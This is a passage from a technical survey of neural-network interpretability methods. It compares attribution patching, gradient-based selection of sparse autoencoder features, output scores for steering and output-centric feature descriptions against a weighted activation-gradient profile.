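The estimated effects add up to −6, the actual difference between the two logits. Both methods pick out h₁ and h₄ and miss h₃, which doesn't differ between the groups. Attribution patching also shows that changing h₄ lowers the logit, which the sign in the weighted profile doesn't show. Replacing each x′ with the baseline turns attribution patching into an average of g × (b − h). A weighted profile differs from this only in its sign convention, absolute gradients, mask rescaling and separate averages.

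Attribution patching is the better choice for estimating what would happen if a unit took another value, but it has the usual weaknesses of gradients, as its results on GPT-2 Large showed. Positive and negative effects can also cancel when averaged across pairs, so it helps to average their absolute values as well.

Attribution patching needs pairs of inputs, which limits its use on speech. Two text prompts that differ only in a name can have the same length and match word by word, but two recordings of different words differ in speed, voice and timing, so copying an activation from a moment in one recording to a moment in the other may make no sense. For speech, it therefore needs alignment as much as a weighted profile does. Comparing each recording with a baseline is easier, but the analyst loses the precise contrast that makes pairs useful.

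### Selecting autoencoder features by gradient

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features. These come from a learned set that has many more features than the layer has neurons. Researchers use sparse autoencoders on language models because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, while many of these features respond to only one. Each feature can serve as a unit in the methods above.

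*Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much gradients help in choosing features. Its method, GradSAE, multiplies each feature's activation by its gradient at every token (a word or part of a word) and averages the products over the input. The comparison method averages the activations alone.

The researchers tested both methods on questions about short passages of text, using the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. The autoencoder had 131,000 features, of which about 103 were active per example. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly, so the starting score was 100%. For each question, they ranked the features, set the highest-ranked ones to zero at every token, and counted how many answers still matched exactly.

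| Features set to zero | Ranked by activation | Ranked by activation times gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| 20 | 85.5% | 39.5% |
| 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |
| About 51 | 53.4% | 30.6% |

In layer 9, removing ten features made the model lose about six times as many correct answers when the ranking included the gradient as when it used activations alone. Removing the lowest-ranked features there had almost no effect with either ranking. In layers 20 and 31, removing about half the active features left 73.8% and 69.5% of the answers correct with the activation ranking, but only 9.1% and 6.5% with the gradient ranking. A smaller test on Llama 3 found a difference in the same direction.

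The overlap between rankings helps explain the difference. When two questions concerned the same passage, 90% of their top features by activation were the same. Including the gradient reduced the overlap to 50%. The activations mostly reflect the passage, which both questions share, while the gradient picks out the features that matter for the particular answer.

The GradSAE experiment is some of the clearest evidence for combining activations with gradients, but it is weaker evidence for a weighted profile. GradSAE estimates how much the output changes when a feature is set to zero, and the experiment measures nearly the same thing on the same question. A good result was therefore likely unless saturation or interactions between features made the estimate inaccurate. Choosing units for a group mask is harder because it requires predicting which units matter for inputs that were not part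 of the average.

The comparison method also differs from an unmasked profile because Shu and colleagues did not subtract a baseline, so features that are active on almost any text can rank highly. Subtracting the average over other passages would remove many of these features and might reduce the gradient's advantage. GradSAE also multiplies before averaging, so its success is not evidence that separate averages would work as well. Running the previous section's comparison of rankings on held-out questions would distinguish between these explanations.

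In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the top features for one question with those for another question about the same passage, to see whether the model would answer the second question instead. With ten features, it did so in 8.0% of cases using the gradient and 4.6% without it. The gradient helped, but the low success rates show that features that are necessary for an answer are often not enough to produce a different one.

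### Input and output scores

Replacing features in this way is a form of steering, or changing a model's internal activity to influence what it writes. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) that steering often fails because researchers choose features by the text that activates them. They propose two scores to distinguish what a feature detects from how it affects the model's output.

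Both scores start from the 20 tokens that a feature's direction would promote if it went straight to the model's output layer. The input score is the share of the tokens that activate the feature most strongly that are on this list. For the output score, the researchers give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and raise the feature to a very high value. They take the listed token that the model now ranks highest and compute

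score = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

minus the same quantity without the intervention. The score is close to 1 if the feature makes the model almost certain to write one of its own tokens next.

The researchers tested 100 random features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, 6,800 in total. In the first half of the layers, input scores were mostly high and output scores close to zero, while the last third showed the reverse. Few features scored highly on both. A feature in layer 8 that responded to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Raising it did nothing at first and eventually made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing the phrase "primary school". A feature for "hair" in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and raising it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

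Filtering by output score improved steering. Without a filter, the generated texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from a feature's list. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised this to 1.1 to 1.4, while removing random features made no real difference. This test is partly circular, because the same 20 tokens define both the output score and success. The AxBench benchmark is a more independent check. It rates whether a text contains the concept, is fluent and follows its instruction.

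| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder steering, as AxBench first reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| The same method, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| With an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement, which is true relative to the original AxBench figures. But relative to their own rerun, the filter improved the score by a factor of only 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. The filter also removes concepts whose features score badly, so its average covers an easier set of concepts than the other methods' scores do. Prompting still works about twice as well.

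A gradient mask estimates whether a unit matters for the particular predictions being studied, while the output score measures what the model writes when the unit is very active. Because the output score uses a large intervention, saturation at the original activation cannot hide an effect, and the score can find features that are inactive on the group's inputs. But it only measures whether a feature promotes its own list of tokens. An early feature may have a large effect by activating later features, in which case it would have a high gradient and a low output score. A low output score is therefore a reason not to steer with a feature, but it doesn't show that the feature is irrelevant.

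### Describing features by their effects

The same distinction affects the labels researchers give features. Automated systems usually show a language model the texts that most activate a feature and ask it for a description. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) compares this with two output-based methods. One uses the tokens that the feature's direction would promote at the output layer. The other raises the feature's activation on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' logits change most.

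They tested the descriptions on about 12,000 features and neurons from four language models, in two ways:

- **Input test.** A language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to its description and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average.
- **Output test.** The researchers generated texts while raising the feature and while raising each of two others. The description passed if a language model could match it to the right texts, which it would do a third of the time by guessing.

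Descriptions based on activating texts did better on the input test, and those based on outputs did better on the output test, often by wide margins, up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining the methods usually gave the best results on both. The researchers note that the output test is noisy and that the input test is easy to pass, since any difference in the right direction counts.

In a manual comparison of 100 pairs of descriptions, the two descriptions were similar in 41% of cases. In 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input description, and in 13% the two had no clear connection. In the remaining 23%, they described different aspects that made sense together. For example, one feature was active on text about business competition and promoted words about war, which fits phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The sample included only descriptions that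 had passed both tests, so disagreement is probably more common among all features.

Like a description based on activating texts, a weighted profile doesn't show which answers a unit promotes. Raising a channel in the letter model and recording which letters' logits rise or fall would show this. The other output-based method, which applies the output layer directly to a unit's direction, would be harder to transfer. In a transformer, each layer adds its result to a running total that is passed to the output layer, so the method can be applied to a direction from any layer. The speech models have no such running total, so it could be applied only to their last hidden layer.

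Output-based descriptions can also reveal features that an average misses. Some autoencoder features never activate on the texts that researchers use to study them, so their value in a weighted profile of those texts is always zero, whatever their gradient. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such features and wrote new prompts from their output-based descriptions and tokens. These prompts activated 62% of the features trained on the running total and 9% of those trained on the feed-forward layers.

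### Matching the method to the question

A weighted profile is most useful for comparing a network's responses to many groups, especially when the inputs are hard to interpret visually. It covers every unit in a layer and doesn't require concept examples or matched pairs. Averaging signed products for each input is better for finding which units produced the answers. To understand what a single unit does, it is better to examine examples chosen by relevance, or to raise the unit's activation and observe the output.

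| Method | What it averages | When relevance enters | Result | Compared with a weighted profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted profile | Activations and absolute gradients, separately over a group | After averaging | A value for each unit and group | |
| Grad-CAM | Gradients over the positions of one input | Before adding up the channels | A heat map | Better at locating evidence in one image, worse at identifying channels |
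| TCAV | The sign of a logit's change along a concept direction, over a class | For each input, before averaging | The share of inputs whose logit rises | Better for testing a chosen concept, worse for finding unexpected units |
| Concept relevance propagation | Nothing | When ranking example inputs | Examples and a heat map for each channel | Better at showing what a channel detects, worse at showing what is typical of a group |
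| Prototypical concept-based explanations | Relevance values within each cluster of a class | Before clustering | Typical examples of each way to reach an answer | Better for mixed groups, worse for comparing a group with a baseline |
| Attribution patching | Activation difference times gradient, over pairs | For each pair, before averaging | An estimated effect for each unit | Better at estimating effects on the output, worse if inputs cannot be paired |
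| GradSAE | Activation times gradient, over the tokens of one input | At each token, before averaging | A ranking of autoencoder features | Better at finding features behind one answer, worse at describing a group |
| Output score | Nothing | Through a large intervention on a neutral prompt | One score for each feature | Better for choosing features to steer with, worse for explaining particular predictions |
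| Output-based descriptions | Changes in logits over random prompts, in one of the two versions | Through an intervention or the output weights | A description in words | Better at showing what a unit promotes, worse at showing which groups activate it |
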